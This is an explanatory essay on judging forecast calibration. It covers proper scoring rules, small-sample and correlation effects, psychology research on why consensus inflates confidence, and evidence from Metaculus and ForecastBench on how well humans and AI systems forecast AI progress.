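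In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show how much it can matter whether a score is proper. They studied 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The typical error was about 1.5 times what the spread between the runs implied, so the forecasts were overconfident. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by different factors to see which gave the best average score. The best factor was between 1.6 and 2.4 under four proper scores, but 0.05 or less under two improper ones.

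The share of forecasts on the correct side of 50% is a proper score, but not a strictly proper one. Forecasters can't expect to score better by lying, but 51% and 99% always get the same score, so the score gives them no incentive to work out which is right.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident errors far more than the Brier score does. The table shows the scores when an event does not happen.

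| Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives 99.9% to an event that doesn't happen scores only slightly worse than one who gives it 99%. The logarithmic score penalizes the 99.9% forecast by 2.3 points more. If the event does happen, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the logarithmic score by only about 0.009, so stating 99.9% is worthwhile only if the forecaster really is that confident.

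The Brier and logarithmic scores can rank forecasters differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers: The Triptych* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, at 0.184 against 0.193. But the agency's logarithmic score was infinite, because at least once it gave zero probability to an outcome that occurred.

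The economist Reinhard Selten thought it unacceptable for a scoring rule to treat giving zero probability to an event that happens as an unforgivable error. Under such a rule, one careless zero can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts. But the Brier score barely distinguishes a 1% chance of a catastrophe from a 0.1% chance, and that difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing it. Dimitriadis and colleagues see no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper rule over the others.

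### Scoring forecasts of quantities

For forecasts of quantities, the simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. Analysts can check single percentiles the same way. For example, about a quarter of outcomes should fall below the forecasts' 25th percentiles.

Coverage ignores how wide the ranges are and how far they miss by. The quantile score, also called the pinball score, takes both into account. *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (2024) uses it alongside coverage to judge forecasts of electricity prices. If a forecaster gives *r* as the percentile at level *q*, and the outcome is *x*, the penalty is:

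*q*(*x* − *r*) if the outcome is above *r*, and (1 − *q*)(*r* − *x*) if it is below

For the 75th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 for each point the forecast is too low and 0.25 for each point it is too high. Because the penalty for being too low is three times as large, the forecaster does best by choosing a value that the outcome is three times as likely to fall below as above. That value is the 75th percentile, so the rule rewards honesty here too.

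Two of the invented ride-hailing forecasters gave a median of 25% for the share of driverless trips, one with a range of 23–27% and the other with a range of 12–45%. If the true figure is 26%, the penalties for the three percentiles add up to 1.5 for the narrow range and 8.75 for the wide one. If the true figure is 41%, they add up to 23 for the narrow range and 16.25 for the wide one. A narrow range therefore gets a smaller penalty than a wide one when it is near the truth, but a larger penalty when it is far from it.

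Good coverage and narrow ranges do not guarantee good forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a process that is more predictable at some times than at others, and used three methods to produce 100,000 ranges each. All three had about 95% coverage, as intended. The method with the narrowest ranges, averaging 3.79, did worse on a proper score for ranges than one that averaged 4.00. Its ranges were narrower on average because it gave a single point instead of a range when the outcome was most uncertain.

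### Biased medians and ranges of the wrong width

A forecaster's ranges can miss too often because they are too narrow or in the wrong place. Coverage alone can't distinguish these problems, but we can tell them apart by sorting the outcomes according to where they fall in the forecaster's own percentiles. The table shows this for five invented forecasters who each answered 40 questions. A calibrated forecaster should have about ten outcomes in each quarter of the percentile range.

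| Forecaster | Below 25th percentile | 25th to 50th | 50th to 75th | Above 75th percentile | Inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Ranges too narrow | 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Ranges too wide | 2 | 18 | 18 | 2 | 36 |
| Medians much too low | 1 | 2 | 6 | 31 | 8 |
| Medians slightly too low | 5 | 8 | 10 | 17 | 18 |

Two of these forecasters captured only 8 of 40 outcomes in their ranges. The one with narrow ranges has medians that are too high as often as they are too low, and should widen the ranges. The one with very low medians should raise the forecasts. The forecaster in the last row has nearly perfect coverage, so checking coverage alone would not reveal that 27 of the 40 outcomes were above the median.

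Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, a guide to software for scoring forecasts, that bias is a form of miscalibration. They describe a chart that works like the table but has more columns. The chart is U-shaped if the ranges are too narrow, humped if they are too wide, and sloped if the forecasts are biased. They also warn that a flat chart doesn't prove that forecasts are calibrated in every way that matters. Someone whose forecasts are too low on one topic and too high on another can produce a flat chart overall.

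### How much a small sample can show

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 20 forecasts at 90% will get 18 right on average, but will get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time by chance. Chance can also hide overconfidence. If the events happen only 80% of the time, a forecaster who gives them all 90% will still get 18 or more right about 21% of the time.

Luck also makes measured miscalibration greater than zero for almost everyone. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 20 independent forecasts at 90% has an expected miscalibration of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.0045, almost as large as the 0.005 in the opening example. That example had 50 forecasts at 90%, and a calibrated forecaster would get 40 or fewer right only about 2.5% of the time. A gap between 90% confidence and 80% accuracy is therefore much stronger evidence of overconfidence with 50 forecasts than with 20.

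All these figures are calculated on the assumption that the questions are independent, which is often untrue. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well AI systems forecast, gives an example. Whether the U.S. stock market reaches a record high is probably unrelated to whether Spain wins the next World Cup, but closely related to whether there is a recession. Many AI questions are also related. One strong new model can break records on a dozen benchmarks in the same month, and a forecaster who didn't expect it will be wrong about all of them.

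If every pair among *n* questions has correlation *r*, the variance of the average result is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be for independent questions. The questions therefore carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, 20 questions carry about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number of independent questions can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, which is two here. For 20 forecasts at 90%, the number of correct answers typically varies by about 1.3 either way if the questions are independent, but by about 4.3 with this correlation, so getting only 14 right would be unremarkable.

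The relevant correlation is between one forecaster's errors on different questions, not between different forecasters' answers. Questions worded in opposite directions can offset one another, since faster progress than expected makes "yes" more likely on some and "no" more likely on others. Because nobody knows the exact correlation in practice, Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of calibration in most applied work. The bands that Dimitriadis and colleagues draw around the diagonal also assume that the cases are independent or at least interchangeable. Questions spread over many topics and years give better evidence than a large batch about the same few months.

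### Questions that settle early

Forecasts of whether something will happen by a deadline can also distort a record if they are scored early. Suppose someone gives each of 100 milestones a 30% chance of being reached within ten years, and those chances are all correct. After two years, perhaps seven have been reached. Those seven questions have settled as "yes", but none of the others can settle as "no" until the ten years are up. Anyone who scores only the settled questions will find that events given a 30% chance happened every time.

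In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) demonstrated the problem with a simulated forecaster who knew the true probability of every event. This forecaster's probabilities appeared too low until all the deadlines had passed. Lehmann then examined 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 questions from Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast events. Only 35 of the questions had settled while their deadlines were still in the future, but including them raised the measured frequency of events for a given forecast by about 1.5 percentage points.

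A list of AI milestones that arrived ahead of schedule will make forecasters look too cautious even if they were not. The remedy is to score only questions whose deadlines have passed, as Metaculus does in its public track record. Asking forecasters for probabilities for every year also helps, because part of a long-range forecast can then be scored early.

### A crowd's calibration and its members'

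A pooled forecast can be calibrated differently from the individual forecasts in it. Suppose two people forecast a set of events, half of which happen. One always knows the outcome and says 0% or 100%, while the other knows nothing and always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average is underconfident because it gives 75% to every event that happens and 25% to every event that doesn't.

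Forecasters' errors can also cancel out when their forecasts are averaged. If 70% of a set of events happen, and one forecaster gives each event a 90% chance while another gives each a 50% chance, their average forecast of 70% is calibrated even though neither forecaster is. A forecasting website's good record therefore doesn't show that a typical user's forecasts can be trusted, and a poor record doesn't show that its users are individually overconfident.

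A large crowd cannot make up for a small number of questions. If 2,000 people answer 64 questions, there are still only 64 outcomes to check the crowd's forecasts against.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

In 2023 Metaculus published an analysis of its own record on AI. It covered 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users, and 88 questions about quantities or dates. The site pools forecasts in two ways. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good records and makes the result more extreme.

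For quantities and dates, the analysis used the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores of every forecast of the form "the answer will be below this value". Lower scores are better. The baselines are a constant 50% for yes-or-no questions and probability spread evenly over the allowed range for quantities and dates.

| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions | Quantities and dates |
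|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus disputed a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance", which was based on a score of 0.237 for a smaller set of questions. It argued that 0.207 is clearly better than 0.25, and that AI questions may simply be hard. In a simulation, even a perfectly calibrated Community Prediction would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. On the reliability diagram, about half of the 50% confidence intervals touched the diagonal, as expected from a calibrated forecaster.

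These results are compatible with good calibration but are weak evidence for it. The simulation treated the questions as independent, but if their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, the 64 questions would carry about as much information as nine independent ones. A constant forecast of 50% is also easy to beat. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve as "yes". If that was also true of the AI questions, someone who always said 30% would have scored 0.21, almost the same as the Community Prediction and somewhat worse than the Metaculus Prediction.

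The evidence of skill is stronger for quantities and dates, although a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range is easy to beat when that range is wide. The Community Prediction did better than the Metaculus Prediction on these questions, and its lead was clearer on the logarithmic score. In the discussion below the analysis, a Metaculus researcher explained that the community had been overconfident on the questions where it did worst. The Metaculus Prediction made those forecasts more extreme, which increased the errors, and the logarithmic score penalized them heavily.

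Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked for bias in a separate set of Metaculus forecasts, commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had been resolved. The forecasts on these questions showed no evidence of bias overall, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When the true figure fell below a forecast's median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, it would be four times as likely to fall between the 10th and the 50th as below the 10th, so at least some of the ranges did not extend low enough.

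By contrast, Prieto found very weak evidence of underconfidence in forecasts on 23 yes-or-no questions from an earlier, smaller Metaculus tournament on AI. If the estimate is right, events given a 70% chance would happen about 85% of the time, but 23 questions are far too few to establish that.

More recent figures for Metaculus look much better, but they cover all topics. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives the community a Brier score of 0.084 on 568 yes-or-no questions and 0.100 on a subset of 414. These scores can't be compared directly with the 0.207 for AI, because the questions differ and because scores depend on when the forecasts are taken. The 2023 analysis averaged each forecast over the whole time the question was open. Scores taken just before a question settles are usually better, since the answer is often obvious by then. *exploring metaculus community predictions*, a forum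 post, reports that the community's overall score is 0.126 when averaged over time and 0.092 at settling.

Newer evidence about AI comes from other forecasters, whose errors also varied by subject. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of forecasts for 2025. The pooled forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

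## Why do people feel sure of what nobody disputes?

People tend to be surer of an answer when most others would give it too, whether or not it is right. The psychologist Asher Koriat calls this the consensuality principle and, in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), traces the idea to a puzzling experiment from 1975. Volunteers saw two foreign words with opposite meanings and guessed which meant, say, "beautiful" and which meant "ugly". They were right 58% of the time, slightly better than chance, and seemed to know which guesses to trust. The matches they called wild guesses were right 54% of the time, and the ones they felt best about were right 66% of the time.

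The volunteers had never heard of some of the languages, so they could hardly have recognized a correct translation. Koriat suspected that they were sensing which match would seem natural to most people, and that this match was usually right. A follow-up study therefore included many word pairs that most people get wrong. On those pairs, volunteers were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

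The 2008 study tested the principle on 41 psychology students, who answered 105 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each and rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Koriat deliberately included misleading questions, then sorted the questions by whether at least 28 of the 41 students had chosen the same answer.

| Questions | Number | Average confidence | Correct answers | Correlation between confidence and accuracy |
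|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear majority, right | 35 | 77.8% | 80.6% | +0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 65.0% | 52.6% | +0.04 |
| Clear majority, wrong | 13 | 69.2% | 22.9% | −0.24 |

A positive correlation between confidence and accuracy means that a student's more confident answers were more often right. On the 13 questions that the majority got wrong, the correlation was negative, so more confident answers were more often wrong. Accuracy was almost 58 points lower on these questions than on those the majority got right, but average confidence was less than 9 points lower. The pattern was much the same in the better-informed half of the students, who got 63% of all the questions right, as in the other half, who got 53%.

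### Why the popular answer feels right

The students answered alone, so their confidence could not have come from seeing that others agreed. Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposes that people think of a handful of considerations, choose the answer that most of them support, and feel more sure the more consistently those considerations support it. People with similar experience draw on much the same considerations, so if most of these support one answer, most people will choose it and feel sure of it.

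Suppose that 70% of the considerations in the pool favor answer A, and that each person samples seven at random. About 87% of people will then choose A, and 38% of those people will find that at least six of their seven considerations agree. The other 13% will choose B because they drew an unusual sample, and only 3% of them will find agreement that strong. More than three-quarters of them will have a split of four to three, which feels like a close call. People in the minority are therefore less sure on average, even if B is correct.

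Koriat's reanalysis of the 2008 data fits this account. Students were 70.9% sure of majority answers and 64.6% sure of minority answers, and the gap grew to about 20 points on the questions with the most agreement. The same pattern appears within individuals. Three women did a word-matching task 20 times, and each was more confident when she gave her usual answer. Studies of social beliefs, political attitudes and judgments of length and area gave similar results.

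On this view, confidence measures how likely people are to give the same answer again. *Subjective Confidence as a Monitor of the Replicability of the Response* (Koriat, 2024) develops this point further. When the students answered the general-knowledge questions a second time, they repeated 95% of the answers they had been surer of and 74% of the rest. Confidence is still useful on ordinary questions, because most of what people know about them supports the correct answer.

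People who forecast AI also share a pool of considerations, including benchmark charts, company announcements and well-known essays. If most of this material points one way, forecasters who never speak to one another can reach the same conclusion and each feel sure of it. Their confidence then reflects how one-sided the material is, which may have nothing to do with what will happen. This is an extrapolation, since none of Koriat's experiments involved forecasts, but it is reasonable given the range of tasks they covered.

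### Spurious consensus

Seeing that others agree can raise confidence further, even when the agreement carries little information. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) asked people to estimate the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt. Participants then saw three advisers' estimates and could revise their own. They earned a bonus for accuracy and could bet on their final answers.

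The advisers' estimates came from a pool of 100 made by earlier participants. On half the trials the experimenters drew three at random, and on the other half they picked the three closest to the participant's own first estimate. The experimenters used an on-screen heading to tell participants which method had produced the estimates.

According to a paper quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence*, advice made participants more confident only when the experimenters had picked opinions close to the participants' own. Participants bet on 58% of their final estimates after seeing those opinions and on 42% after seeing random ones, even though they knew how the experimenters had chosen the advice. But Yaniv and colleagues reported at a 2008 conference that the final estimates were more accurate after random opinions.

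A made-up example shows why the random opinions help more. Suppose a serving has 150 calories and someone guesses 250. The three closest estimates in the pool might be 240, 250 and 260. They look like strong support, but someone who had guessed 350 would probably have seen three estimates near 350. Three random estimates might be 120, 170 and 220. Their disagreement is unsettling, but their average of 170 would move the guess toward the truth. A person who reads only forecasters with similar expectations about AI is like the participants who saw the closest opinions.

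People also misjudge how many independent opinions they have heard. Yousif et al. (2019) describe an "illusion of consensus", in which many reports that all rely on one source persuade people about as well as reports with separate sources. The effect appeared even among participants who had just said that a true consensus was more believable than a false one. The University of Michigan's *Popular opinion not always so popular* describes experiments in which hearing one person repeat an opinion made it seem almost as popular as hearing several people express it.

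Trusting agreement can be reasonable. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier argue in *How wise is the crowd* that people whose answers converge tend to be more accurate, provided their estimates are independent and unbiased. In six experiments with 1,197 people in the UK, participants trusted informants who agreed, but less so when the informants shared a systematic bias, so people can take bias into account at least some of the time. Agreement among forecasters deserves less extra confidence the more their errors overlap.

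### Hard questions and easy questions

Early experiments on general knowledge found a lot of overconfidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that when people gave their answers a 90% chance of being right, they were typically right about 75% of the time. In some studies, people were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were certain.

In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident where they got more right. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. It suggests that people can have too little confidence in an undisputed prediction as well as too much.

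Part of the effect is regression to the mean. Someone who has a 75% chance of answering any question correctly, and always says "75%", is perfectly calibrated. By luck, they might still get 13 right in one batch of 20 questions and 17 in another. A researcher who calls the first batch hard and the second easy will find them 10 points overconfident on the hard questions and 10 points underconfident on the easy ones. With new questions of the same kind, both gaps would tend to shrink toward zero. Regression can also occur without luck. If some topics are harder than they look and others are easier, even a sensible person will be too sure about the first group and not sure enough about the second.

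On a question with two answers, confidence runs only from 50% to 100%, and these limits add to the effect. When people make random errors in stating their confidence, those who are nearly certain can err only downward, and those who are guessing can err only upward.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson measured how much these problems matter in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000), using 17 samples of questions from their own laboratory. In the raw data, each 10-point fall in accuracy came with 6.3 more points of overconfidence. After they corrected for the ends of the scale and for chance errors in measured accuracy, the figure fell to 2.0 points, and its confidence interval included zero. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009), Merkle worked out mathematically when the effect must appear. He concluded that all types of judges show it in almost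 all cases, so researchers can learn little about how people think from finding it.

The way researchers choose questions also affects how overconfident people appear. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 samples of questions that researchers had selected in the usual way with 35 drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% in both groups. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so almost all the overconfidence disappeared when nobody had picked the questions for being interesting or tricky.

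These objections weaken the claim that people have a built-in bias toward overconfidence, but they don't help anyone decide how far to trust a particular prediction. Koriat's students were slightly underconfident when the majority was right and overconfident by 46 points when it was wrong. The second gap is far too large to be due to chance, although it is partly a result of Koriat's search for misleading questions. A panel that gives an undisputed AI prediction a 90% chance may be facing an easy question, for which 98% would have been better calibrated, or a misleading one, for which 40% would have been. The forecasters may feel about equally sure in both cases.

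### How an undisputed prediction escapes checking

A record of past forecasts could show which kind of error is more common, but undisputed predictions often go unrecorded, and many are never given a probability. When two people disagree about whether AI will automate most accounting by 2030, one may propose a bet, which requires them to state odds and agree on a definition. When everyone agrees, nobody has a reason to ask for either. One person who says that AI "will obviously keep improving at accounting" might mean 80% and another 99.9%, so even if the prediction fails, nobody can say how wrong either of them was. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, note that forecasts in words are hard to score or combine, and that they limit accountability because it is unclear what would count as a good one. They add that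 intelligence analysts may avoid testable forecasts for fear of blame.

Loose wording can also make people seem to agree. Suppose three people accept that "AI will transform education within ten years". One means that most students will use a chatbot for homework, which all three would consider nearly certain. Another means that schools will abandon written coursework, and the third means that most children will learn mainly from an AI tutor. The three might put the chance of that last outcome at 5%, 30% and 70%. Their shared prediction hides this disagreement, and ten years later each could find some evidence that the prediction came true. In the survey question about AI in classrooms, ambiguous wording exaggerated disagreement instead.

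A prediction can depend on a chain of steps, each of which seems too likely to argue about. Suppose driverless cars will provide most U.S. ride-hailing trips by a certain date if sensors become cheap, large states allow the service, no crash leads to a ban, factories build enough cars, insurers cover them, riders accept them and fares fall below those of human drivers. If each step has a 90% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all seven is 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48%. For all seven to have a 90% chance, each would need about 98.5%. If the 90% estimates are too high and the true chance of each step is 80%, the chance of all seven is only 21%.

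The words "given that the earlier ones have happened" are essential. If someone instead judges each of seven steps on its own and gives each a 90% chance, the chance of the whole chain could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. It is 90% if the steps always succeed or fail together, for example because they all depend on whether the technology is safe, and 30% if no two steps ever fail together. Multiplying the seven separate judgments can therefore make a prediction look much less likely than it is.

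The outcome could also happen without the whole chain. Fares might stay high, for instance, and riders might still prefer driverless cars. If the outcome has a 30% chance of happening even when the chain breaks, its total chance is about 63%. Breaking a prediction into steps is a good way to find hidden doubt, but multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives only the chance of reaching the outcome by that route.

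### The cost of sounding strange

Some predictions go undisputed because the people who doubt them keep quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2026 that people underrate outcomes that sound strange because they are penalized for voicing them. Researchers risk immediate ridicule if they publicly predict something bizarre, but they lose little if they miss a surprise along with everyone else.

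This kind of silence can mislead even the people who stay silent. Suppose 30 out of 100 researchers think a strange outcome has a real chance of happening, but only five of them say so. Everyone else concludes that hardly anyone takes the idea seriously, including the 25 who privately agree with it, and some of those 25 may lower their own estimates as a result.

One could reasonably reply that an outcome often sounds strange because nothing like it has ever happened, and that such outcomes rarely happen. If so, strangeness is a fair sign of a low base rate, and a forecaster who ignored it would usually be wrong.

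Both points can be true, because they concern different evidence. Suppose that 2% of predictions that sound this strange come true, and that experts would speak up freely if they saw one coming. They might then be four times as likely to stay silent if the outcome is not coming as if it is, so their silence would lower the estimate from 2% to about 0.5%. If fear of ridicule keeps everyone quiet in either case, their silence is not evidence and the estimate should stay at 2%. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat silence as evidence against a strange outcome, but raising the estimate above the base rate takes specific evidence about that outcome.

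The remaining difficulty is choosing the base rate. Predictions about earlier technologies are a natural comparison, but someone who expects AI to be different will reject that comparison, and the disagreement is often about whether AI is different.

Surveys can make it easier to dissent by keeping answers anonymous and rewarding accuracy. Moore and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the social setting matters. Earlier research suggested that group discussion would increase overconfidence, partly because people suppress dissent to keep the peace. In their tournament, forecasters who worked in teams were slightly less overconfident than those who worked alone. Moore and colleagues speculate that this was because team members were strangers who interacted only online and whose only aim was accuracy.

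### Do training and feedback help?

The tournament tested training with 2,860 volunteers, who made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions about world events over three years. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams of about 15, and to get an hour of online training or none. The training advised forecasters to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions and use statistical models where possible. It also warned them about overconfidence and excessive caution. In the table, accuracy is how often the outcome that a forecaster considered most likely actually happened.

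| Group | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

An hour of training cut overconfidence by about half among people working alone, and the benefit lasted through the forecasting year. Training mainly lowered people's confidence, while teamwork mainly improved their accuracy. Without training, the difference in overconfidence between teams and individuals was not statistically significant.

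The volunteer forecasters were least reliable when they were surest. Events they called certain happened only 84% of the time, while events they gave a 95% chance happened 90% of the time. But the tournament provides little evidence about undisputed predictions, because its sponsor avoided questions about events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely.

The evidence on feedback is mixed. All the forecasters received regular Brier scores, and Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that this helped, but they had no comparison group without scores. People with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. Forecasts of advanced AI get much slower feedback than the tournament's questions, which stayed open for 114 days on average. In an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, which Moore and colleagues cite, political experts were overconfident by more than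 20 points on long-term questions in their own fields.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports that outcome feedback and proper scoring rules did not improve calibration in earlier experiments. It tested whether people could learn by watching an AI system express uncertainty. Three hundred novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They made 100 judgments with feedback, practiced with an AI system that was right about 94% of the time, and then made new judgments without feedback or AI.

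All participants saw the same system's predictions, but in different forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and therefore often close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only its yes-or-no answers. Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated, with the miscalibration part of its Brier score falling from 0.063 to about 0.041. Its accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points, but the other groups' accuracy rose by similar amounts.

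At the start, almost half of the answers were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher, far more extreme than the participants' accuracy justified. The overcautious system seems to have taught people to give fewer such answers, without making them much better at telling which images justified them. *Categorical Confidence* (Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, 1983) had raised the same concern about earlier training methods. Few had worked, and those that did may only have told people which way to shift their answers.

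Being more cautious in general helps people who are overconfident about most things. It would worsen the calibration of someone who gives 90% to undisputed predictions that come true 98% of the time, and it would not help anyone identify the misleading questions that everybody gets wrong.

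## When does agreement justify more confidence?

Agreement is good evidence only if the forecasters could have made different mistakes. In a simple model, each estimate is the truth plus two errors:

estimate = truth + common error + private error

Each forecaster's error is the sum of a common error, shared by everyone on the panel, and a private error that varies independently from person to person. If *s* is the standard deviation of one forecaster's total error and *r* is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, the common error has variance *rs*² and each private error has variance (1 − *r*)*s*².

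Only the private errors push forecasters apart, so the visible spread of the panel is *s*√(1 − *r*). Averaging *n* estimates divides the private variance by *n* but does nothing to the common error:

error variance of the average = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

The table applies this to a panel forecasting the year of some milestone, with each forecaster typically wrong by 10 years.

| Correlation between errors | Visible spread | Typical error of the average, 10 forecasters | Typical error of the average, 100 forecasters |
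|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 3.2 years | 1 year |
| 0.2 | 8.9 years | 5.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 0.5 | 7.1 years | 7.4 years | 7.1 years |
| 0.8 | 4.5 years | 9.1 years | 9 years |

The panels that agree more are further from the truth. With a correlation *r* of 0.8, asking 100 people instead of 10 barely helps, because the error cannot fall below *s*√*r*, or 8.9 years.

A small spread can also occur because every forecaster is accurate. If 100 forecasters with no common error are each typically wrong by 4.5 years, their spread is 4.5 years and their average is typically wrong by less than six months. The panel in the last row has the same spread, but its average is typically wrong by nine years. To tell the two panels apart, a reader needs a record of past errors or some knowledge of how the forecasters reached their views.

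The spread does reveal something about individuals. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, use an identity called the diversity prediction theorem:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of their average + variance of their estimates

Suppose a milestone arrives in 2045. Three people who forecast 2030, 2040 and 2050 have an average squared error of 91.7, of which 25 comes from the error of their average forecast and 66.7 from their disagreement. Three people who forecast 2039, 2040 and 2041 have an average squared error of only 25.7, but their average is also 2040, so it is just as wrong. People who forecast different dates can't all be right, but their average can be wrong even when they agree closely.

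### Where shared error comes from

Some shared error comes from events nobody could foresee, like the common shocks in Lahiri and Sheng's model. The rest comes from how forecasters form their views.

AI forecasters rely on much of the same evidence. If a popular benchmark overstates how well AI systems do real work, everyone who trusts it will tend to expect milestones too early. Forecasters may also choose the same reference class, the set of past cases they compare AI with. Many of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues compared AI with electricity and personal computers. If AI spreads much faster than those technologies did, their forecasts will all be too low.

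Selection into a group can create both agreement and error. For example, a profession's forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone might follow a bell curve centered on the true year, with a standard deviation of 10 years. If an organization that prepares for the milestone attracts only the half of the profession who expect it earliest, its members' forecasts will have a standard deviation of about 6 years and an average about 8 years too early. The members agree more than the profession does, even though none of them has copied anyone. An organization of skeptics drawn from the other half would average about 8 years too late. Surveys can have a similar problem if people with strong views about AI are more likely to respond.

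### Copying the crowd

Forecasters can also agree because they follow one another. Suppose people announce forecasts in turn, and each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. The first two both say "yes". The third has evidence for "no", but the first two forecasts outweigh it, so the third person reasonably says "yes" too. Everyone after that does the same, for the same reason. Economists call this an information cascade. A hundred people may agree on the basis of two people's evidence, and they will be wrong about 16% of the time, however many more join them.

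Lorenz and colleagues tested a mild form of social influence on 144 students in Zurich. Groups of 12 answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders were recorded in 2006. Each student gave five estimates per question in private and earned money for estimates close to the truth. Between rounds, students saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing, depending on the question.

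When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged, but the groups' collective error did not fall significantly. The true answer also ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates, where someone seeking the group's advice would be less likely to look. Even so, students became more confident than they did when they saw no one else's answers.

The average that students saw was often inaccurate because a few people made enormous guesses. The average first guess for the number of murders was 838, but the true number was 198. The geometric mean of these guesses, which is less sensitive to huge values, was 174.

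Other experiments show that influence can improve estimates. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that people's estimates improved after they saw those of others. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Giving a few people more influence tended to improve the group's average when some initial estimates were extreme, because it gave those estimates less weight. Otherwise, it tended to make the average worse.

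When forecasts converge after discussion, they may have become more accurate or less accurate. Researchers can learn more from agreement if they record each person's forecast before the forecasters see one another's.

AI forecasters can also follow a crowd. ForecastBench, the AI forecasting test introduced earlier, takes half of its questions from prediction platforms and shows forecasters the crowd's probability as it stood ten days before forecasts are due. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It cautioned that the superforecasters had last made forecasts for the test in 2024.

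Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, asked whether entries had improved on the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the price on the day forecasts were due, and none was demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. This comparison is demanding because nobody was shown that price. Even against the older price that forecasters did see, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than someone who repeated it. The superforecasters' median and an AI system from the company Cassi came closest to beating the due-date price.

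The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

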